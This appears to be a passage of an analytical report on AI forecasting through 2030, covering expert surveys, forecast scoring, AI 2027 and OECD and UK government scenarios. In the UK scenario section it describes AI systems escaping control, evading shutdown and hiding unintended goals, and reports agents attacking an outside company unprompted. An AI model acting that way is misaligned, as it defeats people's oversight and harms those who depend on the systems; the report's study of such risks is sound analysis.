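| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence has moved 19 years earlier since 2016, and 12 of those years came between the 2022 and 2023 survey editions, around the arrival of ChatGPT. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey from late 2019, whose respondents gave 2060. Among a small group who had also answered in 2016, the combined date moved later, from 2062 to 2076, although a shift in so small a group could easily be chance.

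Reporting a single year also leaves out most of the forecast. Grace and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which covers the 2023 survey, gives a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Both figures assume that science continues undisrupted. This condition resembles the trend-continuation baseline, but it does not specify whether a long pause or a strict law would count as a disruption.

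### How wording moves the answer

The 2024 respondents put full automation of occupations 56 years after the date by which they expect machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The two dates in each row of the table should be close together. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. If anything, full automation should come slightly earlier, since some tasks belong to no job.

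Sarma and colleagues explain the difference by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But respondents were asked when occupations could be automated, so employers' slowness to adopt AI shouldn't affect the answer, although some may have read the question as including deployment. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, but think that differences in definition and wording explain part of it. The phrase "every occupation" may make people picture the job they think is hardest to automate, whereas "every task" stays abstract.

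The choice of wording matters a great deal for a forecast to 2030. In the 2023 edition, the chance of high-level machine intelligence reaches 10% in 2027, but the chance of full automation doesn't reach 10% until 2037. A government that prepares for anything with at least a 10% chance by 2030 would therefore prepare for high-level machine intelligence but not for full automation. Sarma and colleagues add that different framings of the same milestone can shift the date by 10 to 15 years. A survey might ask for the year in which the chance reaches 50%, for example, or for the chance by a fixed year.

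Some researchers think a looser version of the milestone has already been reached. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026. The poll defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of those polled, 22% said AGI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. A poll this small is weak evidence about researchers in general. The looser definition probably explains much of the difference from 2042, because it leaves out physical work and cost and requires a wide range of tasks instead of all of them.

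### An expert panel and an open crowd

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* announced the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year series of surveys in which AI experts, superforecasters (generalists chosen for their accuracy on past questions) and members of the public answer the same questions. The experts include computer scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists.

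The panel defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's forecasts from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists would agree that such a system existed. If that happened, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

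The experts' 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so they see an even chance of AGI overall only at a later date. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, which falls around 2057 on a straight line between their figures for 2050 and 2065. The same method gives an overall chance of 20% by 2039. These results are approximate because medians from different people don't combine exactly.

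The panel's milestone looks easier than high-level machine intelligence because it excludes physical work and allows the machine to cost more than a person. Yet the panel's date is later than the researchers' survey date of 2042. So besides the definition, the choice of people or the requirement that a majority of them agree must also matter. There is little consensus even within the panel. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half.

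Asking what other panelists will think can also mislead readers. An early question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would choose each as the best match. The institute first presented the answers as probabilities of the three scenarios, then revised its report after critics objected. A forecaster who was certain that progress would be moderate could still expect 20% of panelists to call it rapid, and that 20% would be a forecast of opinion, not the probability of rapid progress. The question also had no option for "none of these".

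Metaculus is a public forecasting website where anyone can answer questions and revise their answers at any time. Its AGI questions define their milestones by specific capability tests, and the harder one includes robotics. In July 2026, Metaculus listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI", with about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", with about 1,900. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates for questions of this type had fallen from about 50 years away to about five, counting from 2025. If that rough figure is right for the harder question, its forecast date has since moved about two years later. Metaculus forecasters volunteer, so their dates may be earlier than the panel's partly because people who expect fast progress are more likely to take part.

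### Questions that resolve by 2030

Forecasts of near-term milestones are easier to check than forecasts of when AGI will arrive. The researchers surveyed for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to do each of the following by 2028: build a payment-processing website from scratch, write a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's new work, and download and fine-tune a language model on its own.

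The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when a model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037. It also asked the panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

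The experts' two answers are hard to reconcile. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 means a doubling about every seven months, and at that pace the horizon would pass eight hours in autumn 2027. Progress would have to slow sharply right after 2026 for the horizon to reach eight hours only in 2030. Different experts may have set the two medians, but a gap this large suggests that many of them answered the longer-range question from a general sense that eight hours was "a few years away" rather than by extending the trend.

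The panel also forecasts how widely people will use AI. According to Portfolio, experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of working hours in the United States by 2030, while the public expects 10%.

In a smaller exercise on the pace of progress, METR (2025) and the institute questioned 8 experts and 10 superforecasters. Cunningham and colleagues report that the participants gave an 8 to 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Those percentages look low given METR's later estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, although that estimate uses a different measure and covers only one company.

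Opinion surveys on 2030 count the people who expect an outcome instead of averaging the probabilities they would give it. If every adult thought an outcome had a 45% chance, a survey of this kind could find that nobody expected it. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% of US adults and 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. The staff know the technology far better than the public does, but they also chose to work at a company that predicts rapid progress, and Anthropic published the survey.

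### Scoring a probability

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, mainly to estimate the chances of catastrophe, but also included shorter-range questions about AI. According to Hadshar, forecasters worked through four stages over four months, with incentives to predict accurately and to write persuasive reasons. The 80 experts and 89 superforecasters estimated, among other things, the probability that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems did so in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3%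 and experts 8.6%, according to Forecasting Research Institute (2025).

The superforecasters' score is therefore (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95, and the experts' is 0.84. Both are far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have earned. Had AI failed to reach gold, both groups would have looked excellent, with scores of 0.0005 and 0.007.

Neither score shows that the forecasts were unreasonable, because unlikely things do happen. If the true chance of an event is q, the average score for a forecast of p is

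(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The q(1 − q) term comes from chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. The (p − q)² term is the forecaster's own error. It disappears only when p equals q, so forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe. Good calibration means that events given a 2.3% chance happen about 2.3% of the time. A calibrated forecaster who gives 2.3% on 100 unrelated questions should expect about two of the events to happen and an average score of about 0.022. If ten happened, the average would rise to 0.096, and the forecaster would clearly be overconfident.

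It would take more questions than this one on the Olympiad to show that either group was generally too cautious. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 20 independent events a 2.3% chance each has a 37% chance of seeing at least one of them happen. The experts did better on this question than the superforecasters, who gave the outcome about a quarter of the probability that the experts did.

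### How the forecasts turned out

Later results mostly point the same way. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares forecasts by superforecasters, researchers, company leaders and himself with what happened over 18 months. He is on the expert panel and says his forecasts on two of its benchmarks were higher than most. The SWE-bench figures in the table come from *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026).

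| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics problems | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, programming problems | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon | 3 to 3.5 hours by end of 2026 (panel medians) | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
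| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% by end of 2025 (an AI forecasting survey) | 81% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 74.5% |

The time-horizon forecast was especially inaccurate. Three days before the survey closed, METR published the 3.1-hour result, which showed nearly all the growth that the panel had expected to take more than eight months.

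The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. According to Todd, the median researcher in the December 2024 survey expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet confirmed the proof. The panel's forecast was much closer. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040, though this still allowed for a wait of a decade or more.

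Todd's explanations for his errors probably apply to other forecasters too. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he forecast a rate between the old one and the new one, but the faster growth continued. He also misread low benchmark scores. On the S-shaped curves that relate capability to scores, a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. People who treat the first rise as a gain of two points and expect a few more points next year will make forecasts that are far too low.

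Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds none. The errors varied by subject. Almost everyone underestimated progress in mathematics, many somewhat underestimated revenue, and forecasts of software repair were too high.

The choice of questions can even reverse the verdict. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions. Of the five it had settled by September, only the one about the Olympiad gold medal had come true. The misses include predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But famous people's boldest claims are a poor sample of all forecasts, and yes-or-no grading doesn't distinguish a prediction that comes true a year late from one that never does. Claude wrote about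 80% of Anthropic's code in 2026, so the prediction about code was early but not absurd at that company.

### AI 2027 and its moving dates

*AI 2027* describes one path in detail without assigning probabilities to most of it, so most of its predictions can't be given a Brier score. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, instead estimated how fast events had moved compared with the scenario. If events take 12 months to reach a point that the scenario reaches in 8, the pace is 0.67.

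In February 2026 they put the overall pace on measurable predictions at about 65%. A later note raised this to about 75%, and by August the group's range was 70 to 90%. In the scenario, the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence happens during 2027, which began 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, so the takeoff would start in December 2027 and end in mid-2029. At 75%, it would start in August 2027 and end in December 2028, so the ten-point difference moves the end date by about seven months.

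The individual grades vary widely. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose 2.5 points by mid-2025, while the scenario had them rising 13. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June. The 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the scenario's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the published graph, which contained an error. The overall figure depends on how these results are combined. Averaging by category gives 58 to 66%, while weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The forecasters chose the less flattering method, which is to their credit, but they were grading their own scenario and decided what counted as a prediction and when it had come true.

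Overall, the scenario was too fast, but it was far closer than most benchmark forecasts. Todd notes that it showed the authors' single most likely course and that their median dates were later. Such a scenario should usually run ahead of events, so actual progress at 75% of its pace is less of a failure than it sounds.

After *AI 2027* came out, its authors moved their dates later, then earlier again during 2026. Their August post, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), reported only slightly earlier dates. Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They use the term for roughly the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given only an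 even chance of this before 2029.

The main reason was METR's report on Anthropic, from which they infer that AI has already made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. If the estimate is right, that forecast has a Brier score above 0.92, almost as bad as the superforecasters' score on the Olympiad, and the group best known for expecting fast progress underestimated it much as everyone else did. METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

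But METR's range for the total speed-up starts at 1.3-fold, and if the true figure is that low, the 1.7-fold acceleration hasn't happened and the August forecast looks fine. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but outsiders can't check the evidence that the company withheld as proprietary. Because the revision is so large and the evidence for it is so hard to check, other people should probably revise their forecasts less than the authors did.

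### Why the record is thin

These results look like a dozen separate tests, but many have a common cause. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers raised scores in competition mathematics, research mathematics and programming together. Anyone who underestimated that method got all of those questions wrong at once. If n questions all have the same correlation r with one another, they carry about as much information as

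n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent questions. For ten questions with a correlation of 0.6, this comes to about 1.6. The correlation is only an illustration, but it shows why a long list of misses may amount to one or two real surprises.

Question writers also tend to choose new benchmarks on which models still do badly, because a saturated test would make an uninteresting question. When the best score is 5%, a forecast can be far too low but only slightly too high. Such benchmarks make underestimates more visible, even if forecasters have no general bias. Nearly all of these outcomes also come from 18 months of unusually fast growth, so someone who learned from them to double every estimate would do badly if growth slowed. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field has too few resolved forecasts to judge how well calibrated its forecasters are.

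Since 2024, forecasts that a technical benchmark would improve much more slowly than its recent trend have usually been wrong, so anyone making one now should be able to name the obstacle that would slow progress. That applies to the expert panel's 2030 date for eight-hour software tasks, which already looks several years too late.

Forecasters' accuracy on benchmarks is only weak evidence of their accuracy on harm. Over the same months, forecasters were badly wrong about mathematics and roughly right about employment. A forecaster who underestimated capability may have underestimated harm too, but may also have underestimated how well people will defend themselves. Past errors about capability should change an estimate of harm only if that estimate assumed weak systems.

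Scores for harm forecasts will also take far longer to become informative. Suppose one forecaster gives a severe event a 0.1% chance and another gives it 5%. If the event doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.000001 and 0.0025, so the second forecaster scores almost as well as the first. It would take about 46 independent questions like this, with no event in any of them, for the record to favour the first forecaster by ten to one. Severe harms from AI won't provide nearly that many independent tests before 2030.

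## Government scenarios for 2030

Two official accounts of AI in 2030 are sets of scenarios. A forecast estimates how likely an outcome is, whereas a scenario describes one possible future in enough detail for an official to ask whether a plan would still work in it. Neither set includes probabilities, so neither can be scored the way a probability forecast eventually can, however slowly the evidence about severe harm comes in.

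The detail that makes a scenario useful also makes it unlikely to come true in full. A scenario with six independent features, each with a 50% chance of occurring, has a 1 in 64 chance of getting all six right. The share of scenarios that include an outcome also isn't the probability of that outcome. Unemployment reaches or exceeds recession levels in two of the five British scenarios below, but that doesn't make the chance 40%, because the scenarios were chosen for their variety.

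The Government Office for Science built its first set of scenarios in 2023 around five "critical uncertainties", factors that are very important and hard to predict. Taking two extremes for each gave 32 combinations. The team discarded the implausible or incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative. The June 2026 set has six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5. Its five published scenarios are a tiny selection, made by judgement, from 15,625 possible combinations.

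Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Their scenarios differ mainly in how capable the best AI systems become. They reviewed the research and interviewed nine technical experts, using trend lines as a supplement.

### Four courses for capability

The OECD presents its four scenarios as a baseline for analysing future developments, and the International AI Safety Report adopted them. For each scenario, the table describes the best AI systems in 2030 and gives the historical precedent that Hobbs and colleagues chose.

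| Scenario | What systems can do unaided | What people still do | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Short, clearly scoped tasks, some worth hours of human work | Write detailed prompts, supply context, review results | Airliner speeds, flat since about 1960 |
| Progress slows | Well-scoped computer tasks worth hours or days | Define the task, give guidance, review important decisions | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
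| Progress continues | Professional digital projects worth about a month | Set the direction and the limits | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Almost all professional digital work, including revising its own broad goals | Collaborate where needed | The falling cost of DNA sequencing |

The precedents show that each shape of curve has occurred before, but not which one AI will follow.

Hobbs and colleagues also score each scenario on nine scales, from language to robotic intelligence, where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. In "stalls", those scores stay the same. In "continues", six of them rise to 4, with social interaction and the two robotics scales at 3. Even in "accelerates", robotics reaches only 4, so a system that outperforms experts at desk work may still be worse than a person at moving around a building site.

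Because capabilities may also advance unevenly, the paper includes eight variants. In "Forgetful AI", systems become creative and good at monitoring their own reasoning, but they can't retain anything new they learn after training. Such a system might finish a long project and be no better at the next one. In "Simple AI Agents", general progress stops, but developers still make existing models better at checking their own work. People could therefore do more with AI even after the underlying models plateaued.

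### Working through the numbers

Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the four courses by extending METR's time horizons. In one chart, they start from GPT-5, which could complete 26-minute software tasks with 80% success in August 2025, and assume an initial doubling time of seven months. June 2030 is 58 months after August 2025.

If each doubling takes r times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

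T(n) = 7 × (1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1)) = 7 × (r^n − 1) / (r − 1) months

When r is 1, T(n) is 7n. Solving T(n) = 58 for n gives the number of doublings by June 2030, and the horizon is then 26 × 2^n minutes. The formula isn't used for "Stalls", which allows one more doubling and then none. The last column gives the paper's own figures for software tasks at 50% success.

| Scenario | Rule | Doublings by June 2030 | 80% horizon | Stated 50% horizon |
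|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | One more doubling | 1 | 52 minutes | 4 hours |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer (r = 1.3) | 4.8 | 12 hours | 2 days |
| Continues | Every doubling takes seven months (r = 1) | 8.3 | 135 hours | 24 days |
| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time (r = 0.9) | 16.7 | 47,000 hours | Over 1 month |

With r at 1.3, the first four doublings take 43 months and the fifth takes another 20, so June 2030 falls within the fifth. With r at 0.9, the curve behaves like the accelerating one in *AI 2027*. Its horizon reaches about 24 years of one person's work in June 2030 and becomes infinite in June 2031, after 7/0.1, or 70, months.

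Most of the gap between the last two columns comes from their different success rates. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 137 minutes on METR's test suite of the time, about five times its 80% horizon. (The paper once gives the 50% horizon as 217 minutes, apparently a misreading of 2 hours 17 minutes.) Eight doublings from 137 minutes make 585 hours, which is 24 days only if each day has 24 hours. Likewise, the paper's "one month" is 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours. METR counts working time, so 585 hours is about three and a half months of one person's work, and the paper's ceiling of "one month" is more than four. Reading "24 days" as a month at the office therefore underestimates the projected system by a factor of three or more.

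On this measure, the "progress continues" scenario is a marked slowdown from recent years. It assumes a doubling every seven months, whereas METR's pace since 2023 is a doubling every 131 days. At METR's pace, the same 26 minutes would grow to about 5,000 hours by June 2030, instead of 135.

The horizons for other kinds of task vary even more. For operating a computer, the 2030 horizon is 3 minutes under "stalls", 3 hours under "slows" and over a month under "continues". The range is this wide because the observed doubling time is four months, which allows many more doublings than in software, so small changes in the rule have very large effects. Autonomous driving had a doubling time of 20 months, and its horizon reaches only about a day even under "accelerates". Both doubling times are based on less data than the one for software.

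Hobbs and colleagues assume in their fastest scenario that each doubling is 10% faster than the last, a figure they call "relatively arbitrary". They estimate that the scenario would arrive in 2027 at 30%, in 2034 at 3%, and in 2037 with no acceleration. These dates are consistent only if the scenario begins about 20 doublings after GPT-5, at a horizon roughly a million times as long. But they stop their curves at one month, fewer than 11 doublings after GPT-5, because they consider the measure unreliable beyond that. A steady seven-month doubling rate would reach the one-month ceiling in late 2031, six years before the 2037 date given for full acceleration.

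### The first nine months

By May 2026, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, more than three times the "stalls" figure for 2030.

Part of the jump could come from METR's new test suite, which raised its estimate of GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55%. If the 80% horizon rose by the same proportion, the starting point becomes 40 minutes and the "stalls" figure 81 minutes, still less than half of 3.1 hours. For the original prediction to hold, the new suite would have had to raise GPT-5's result from 26 to at least 93 minutes. That seems very unlikely, so the "stalls" figure is out of date. The scenario could still come true if progress stopped next year, but the plateau would be higher than the paper supposed.

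The May result doesn't show which of the other three courses AI is on. After nine months, their rules give 62, 63 and 64 minutes, too close for any real test to distinguish. The measured horizon was about three times as long as any of these. Even with the adjusted starting point, it had doubled about every four months, faster than the "accelerates" rule allows at this stage. But a fast start is compatible with any later course. The three rules diverge slowly, giving 2.8, 4.7 and 6.9 hours in August 2027, two years after the starting point. METR's error margins are so wide that even these differences are a weak basis for telling a slowdown from an acceleration.

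Restarting the curves from the May result of 3.1 hours raises the projections for June 2030. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it reaches about 400 hours instead of 135. If each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, it reaches about 60 hours instead of 12. The horizon would reach only 12 hours if it doubled about every two years from now on.

### Five British stories

The Government Office for Science uses three levels of AI capability. At the lowest level, AI systems outperform people at a minority of cognitive tasks. At the middle level, they match an average person at most cognitive tasks and can do most of a remote worker's tasks. At the highest level, they outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability is one of six uncertainties, and differences in the other five lead to different futures from the same technology.

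| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score isn't always good. A 5 for security means that systems stay under control and misuse is limited, but a 5 for labour displacement means that AI replaces large numbers of workers.

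*Slow Burn* is the mildest of the five scenarios. Hostile states use AI agents to sway voters before elections, and many young people depend on AI companions for friendship and therapy. Cyberattacks are common, but defenders generally keep up, and most job losses are among junior staff. In *Open Frontier*, criminals and governments run automated cyber campaigns that last for weeks. Some AI systems escape their operators' control, gather resources, evade shutdown and cause service outages.

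In *Augmented Growth*, unemployment stays stable and the economy booms, but there is less visible damage as workers lose skills and struggle when their AI systems fail. In *Transformation Economy*, unemployment is at recession levels, and only half of the people whom AI replaces find new work. Much of the profit leaves the UK, and cyberattacks do more damage because payment systems depend on AI.

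*Take-Off* is the worst case. During training, the leading AI system has picked up goals its developers never intended, and it hides them well enough that every incident looks isolated and every fix seems to work. It controls critical systems because governments in an arms race have dismissed warnings. Unemployment is above recession levels, and automated military decisions raise the risk of war.

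These three capability levels closely resemble the upper three of the OECD's four, but the resemblance is not independent confirmation, because Hobbs also advised the British team. The nine experts Hobbs and colleagues interviewed included Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, and they thank that report's writing team for its input. Because of these connections, the three official documents, which describe similar futures, may not provide much more evidence together than one would alone.

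### Equal capability, unequal harm

*Slow Burn* and *Open Frontier* describe AI with nearly identical capabilities. In both scenarios, AI writes nearly all code, works about as well as a competent assistant on well-scoped tasks, and still needs occasional human help. Both also include a market correction in 2028 and cuts to safety research, but *Slow Burn* scores 4 for security and *Open Frontier* scores only 2.

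*Open Frontier* differs mainly in who has the models, because open-weight models have nearly caught up with closed ones. Anyone who downloads one can retrain it to remove its safeguards, and its developer cannot monitor its use or withdraw it. Businesses also give their AI systems more access and autonomy than in *Slow Burn*, so an error or a hijacked agent can do more damage. International tension increases the number of attackers. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that openness also helps safety, because more people can test the models, but in this scenario attackers gain more than defenders.

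The other two scenarios, *Augmented Growth* and *Transformation Economy*, differ mostly in their effects on work. Both have capability 3, and in both, AI could do most remote jobs. In *Augmented Growth*, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Companies mainly use AI to produce more, wages rise, and workers spend the extra money in shops and restaurants. In *Transformation Economy*, companies mainly use AI to cut staff. Lower wages then reduce spending, which cancels almost all of the expected growth.

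*Augmented Growth* has more capable systems than *Open Frontier* but the best security score of the five scenarios, because earlier accidents frightened allied governments into agreeing on safety standards and technical research made real progress. A risk estimate based on capability alone would wrongly rank *Augmented Growth* as the riskier of the two.

The authors chose the security scores, so the comparison shows only that they found both combinations believable. None of this measures how much harm open models or bad labour policy would cause. *Open Frontier* is hard to believe in one respect. Its systems are poor at open-ended tasks and need human help, yet its rogue systems coordinate huge numbers of copies and expand their own abilities. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 makes part of this more credible, because it shows that agents can attack an outside company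 without anyone asking them to. It doesn't show that they could survive for long once people tried to stop them.

### Does the harm come from a lack of intervention?

One of the Government Office for Science's main findings is that AI could cause serious, and potentially existential, harms "without government intervention". This finding combines three claims, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

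The claim that AI could cause serious harm is well supported, though more by past events than by the scenarios. The same document cites a 2025 Chinese cyber espionage campaign in which, according to Anthropic, AI automated 80 to 90% of the work. Attackers with the same motives and better tools could do more damage, so serious harm would not require a great leap in capability.

The existential claim rests almost entirely on *Take-Off*. In that scenario, the system has hidden goals and a great deal of control by 2030, but the text places the possible "existential threat" in its outlook to 2040. *Take-Off* therefore warns that a dangerous position could exist by 2030, not that AI might destroy humanity by then.

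The exercise assumed the absence of UK policy, so the phrase "without government intervention" describes that assumption rather than a result. Showing that intervention would prevent harm would require at least one pair of scenarios that differ only in policy, and the set contains none.

In the scenarios, involvement by other governments is associated with both high and low security. *Augmented Growth* combines shared standards with high security. *Take-Off* has the heaviest state involvement, with a public-private partnership controlling the leading American systems and a fully nationalised AI sector in China, but it has the lowest security score. Its governments intervene to win a race. "Government intervention" is therefore too broad a category to test, since it covers both inspecting a dangerous system and rushing it into service.

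The UK also couldn't deal with many of the harms alone. The British government could retrain displaced workers, restrict AI companions for children or require banks to keep backup payment systems, but it could do much less about a misaligned system inside an American partnership. The finding is a reasonable argument for looking for useful policies, but it doesn't identify any.

### What is lost without probabilities

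Both teams have good reasons for not giving probabilities. The experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted had little confidence in their own predictions and disagreed widely. If the British scenarios included a probability of, say, 15% for *Take-Off*, that figure would dominate discussion of them, although nobody could show that it was more accurate than 5% or 30%. Some decisions also don't need probabilities. Malicious use is a problem in all five British scenarios, so better cyber defence is worth having in any of them.

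Despite the refusal to assign likelihoods, the choice of scenarios and the wording of the findings imply some. Hobbs and colleagues report that the levels their experts expected matched "slows" and "continues", which suggests that the other two scenarios are less likely. The Government Office for Science has no equivalent of "stalls". Even its lowest capability score means systems "substantially more capable" than today's, so it gives a plateau at the current level practically no weight. It also expects the market for the most advanced AI to stay highly concentrated, so by its own account *Open Frontier*, in which many companies and countries compete at the frontier, must be one of the less likely scenarios.

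The scenarios have no probabilities attached, so readers supply their own. When the UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted them for its own planning, it assumed high capability and kept only the three scenarios with the most capable AI. This saved effort, but it removed *Open Frontier*, the only scenario in which serious attacks come from fairly limited AI. The department may have had good reasons. If the scenarios had come with even rough probabilities, it would have had to say whether it considered *Open Frontier* unlikely or just less relevant to health care.

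Probabilities matter most when a policy helps in one future and hurts in another. Strict limits on open-weight models might prevent much of the damage in *Open Frontier*, but they could entrench the two American companies that already dominate in *Transformation Economy*. Testing such limits against all five scenarios would reveal this conflict but not resolve it. Wide probability ranges, such as "between 5 and 30%", would have been more useful than none, as long as they came with an explanation of how little evidence supported them.

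### Triggers and the cost of bad timing

Sarma and colleagues advise planners who lack an exact probability to decide in advance what would trigger a reassessment, and to compare the consequences of acting too early with those of acting too late.

The comparison can be written as a simple rule. Let p be the probability of some danger by 2030, E the cost of early action that turns out to be unnecessary, and D the extra damage if the danger comes and the government is late. Acting early is better when

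p × D > (1 − p) × E, or p > E / (E + D)

Suppose that acting needlessly would cost £1 billion and acting late would cost £19 billion. Early action is then worthwhile if the chance that it will be needed is above 5%, so officials who put that chance at 10% and 40% can still agree to act. If acting late would cost only £4 billion, the threshold rises to 20% and they would disagree about whether to act. The rule assumes that early action works, and an official who doubts this should use a lower figure for the cost of acting late.

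Triggers let a government postpone part of that decision. They help only if the warning comes early enough, which depends on the pace of progress. Suppose a government wants new safeguards in place before AI reaches an 80% horizon of 135 hours, the "continues" figure for 2030. It then has to set the trigger below 135 hours by the number of doublings that will happen while it prepares.

| Doubling time | Trigger if preparation takes one year | Trigger if preparation takes two years |
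|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 41 hours | 12.5 hours |
| 4 months | 17 hours | 2.1 hours |
| 3 months | 8.4 hours | 32 minutes |

If a government needs two years to prepare and the doubling time is four months, METR's result of May 2026 had already passed the trigger. If the doubling time is seven months, the trigger was still about 14 months away. Because nobody knows which pace will hold, a cautious government should either set its triggers low or shorten its preparation time, for instance by drafting emergency rules now and passing them only if needed.

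A good trigger should also look different in different futures. The Government Office for Science tells officials to ask what they would need to measure to know which future is approaching, but leaves the choice to them. One candidate from its scenarios is the delay between a closed model and an open-weight model of equal capability. The office estimates that this delay is currently about three months. It is about 18 months in *Transformation Economy*, while in *Open Frontier* it has shortened significantly. A market crash would be less informative, because it happens in both *Slow Burn* and *Open Frontier*. Mass unemployment would come too late, because the sudden job losses start only in 2029 in the two scenarios that include it.

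Triggers based on accidents would fail in *Take-Off*, where the system disguises its incidents. Triggers based on what AI systems can do, and on how much control people have given them, would be safer there. One example is Sarma and colleagues' threshold, the automation of more than half of AI research.

Acting too early can also be easier to correct than acting too late. A government can repeal a testing requirement that proves unnecessary, but nobody can recall a dangerous open-weight model after thousands of people have copied it. This favours acting early on releases that can't be undone. The argument is much weaker for ordinary uses of AI, where delay can also do lasting harm, such as when patients go without better diagnoses. Governments therefore need a separate trigger for each case.

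## Expert estimates of harm if no new safeguards are added

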